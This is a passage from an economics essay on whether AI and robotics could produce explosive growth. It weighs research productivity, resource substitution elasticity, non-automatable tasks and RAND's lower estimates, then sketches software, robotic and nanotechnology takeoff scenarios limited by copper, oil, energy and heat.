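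Their main argument is that research would keep accelerating growth. This requires that doubling everything people can produce more of, such as machines and AI workers, raise output by at least 60%. Today it would raise output by far more, because natural resources earn only about 5% of income. But if resources are fixed in supply and hard to replace, their share of income rises as other inputs grow, and the condition fails once that share passes 32%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, this happens when the other inputs have doubled. With 0.5 it happens when they have grown ninefold, and with 0.75 about 700-fold. Like much else in resource economics, the optimistic conclusion therefore depends on this uncertain elasticity, unless resource supply grows or engineers learn to use less.

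Critics have mostly challenged the claims about research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that research productivity is falling so sharply that forecasts of self-reinforcing growth lose much of their support. Erdil and Besiroglu had already accounted for this decline, deriving their 60% threshold from estimates by Bloom and colleagues. The objection does not apply to Binder's estimates, which assume no research.

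A more relevant objection is that some physical jobs may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task can never be automated, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Both can be right, because twentyfold growth takes about five years at a 59% growth rate, and the growth then stops unless someone has automated the last tasks.

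Economists who use standard growth theory get much lower figures. A simulation by RAND, an American research organisation, found that AI able to replace workers completely would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, compared with AI that only assists them. Part of the gap may arise because goods that become very plentiful also become cheap and count for less in GDP, but that can hardly explain a more than tenfold difference. RAND's estimate is based on how economies have grown, while Binder's is based on how factories are built. No economy observed so far shows which is the better guide.

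### Three kinds of takeoff

Suppose first that AI progress stays in software, with AI doing most cognitive work while people still do the mining and building. The number of workers would then limit physical growth. Even if AI directed them so well that copper use grew by 5% a year, reserves would last 23 years and exploration would have time to add to them, so depletion would hardly matter. The likely shortages are of chips, power plants and grid connections, as in 2025, and better AI would ease them mainly by helping people plan new projects faster.

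If robots took over physical work using current methods, little would change in the first few years while industry retooled. After that, the economy could double every one to two years if governments allowed it and owners reinvested heavily. Materials would probably not prevent the first two or three doublings. Oil would become scarce by about the second doubling, and copper miners would be approaching the mineralogical barrier by the third or fourth. Growth could continue past that point only if solar or nuclear power had replaced oil and aluminium had replaced most copper. These changes would have to happen in less than a decade, whereas similar ones have usually taken several decades, although AI would help.

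Advanced nanotechnology is much harder to assess. Small machines tend to work faster, and an engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that equipment one fifth of the usual size could copy itself in about five weeks. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, so rapid copying is physically possible, but algae cannot transmit electricity over long distances. Binder thinks nanotechnology that had to store and transmit power would take weeks to double, while machines that did everything locally might take days.

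Growth this fast would quickly reach physical limits. If energy use doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's level to the output of solar panels on all the Earth's land in less than five months. If copper use doubled at the same rate, all the copper in the crust would last about 15 months. The machines would have to be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, silicon and aluminium, and growth would be limited by sunlight, space for the machines, and the planet's capacity to shed heat.
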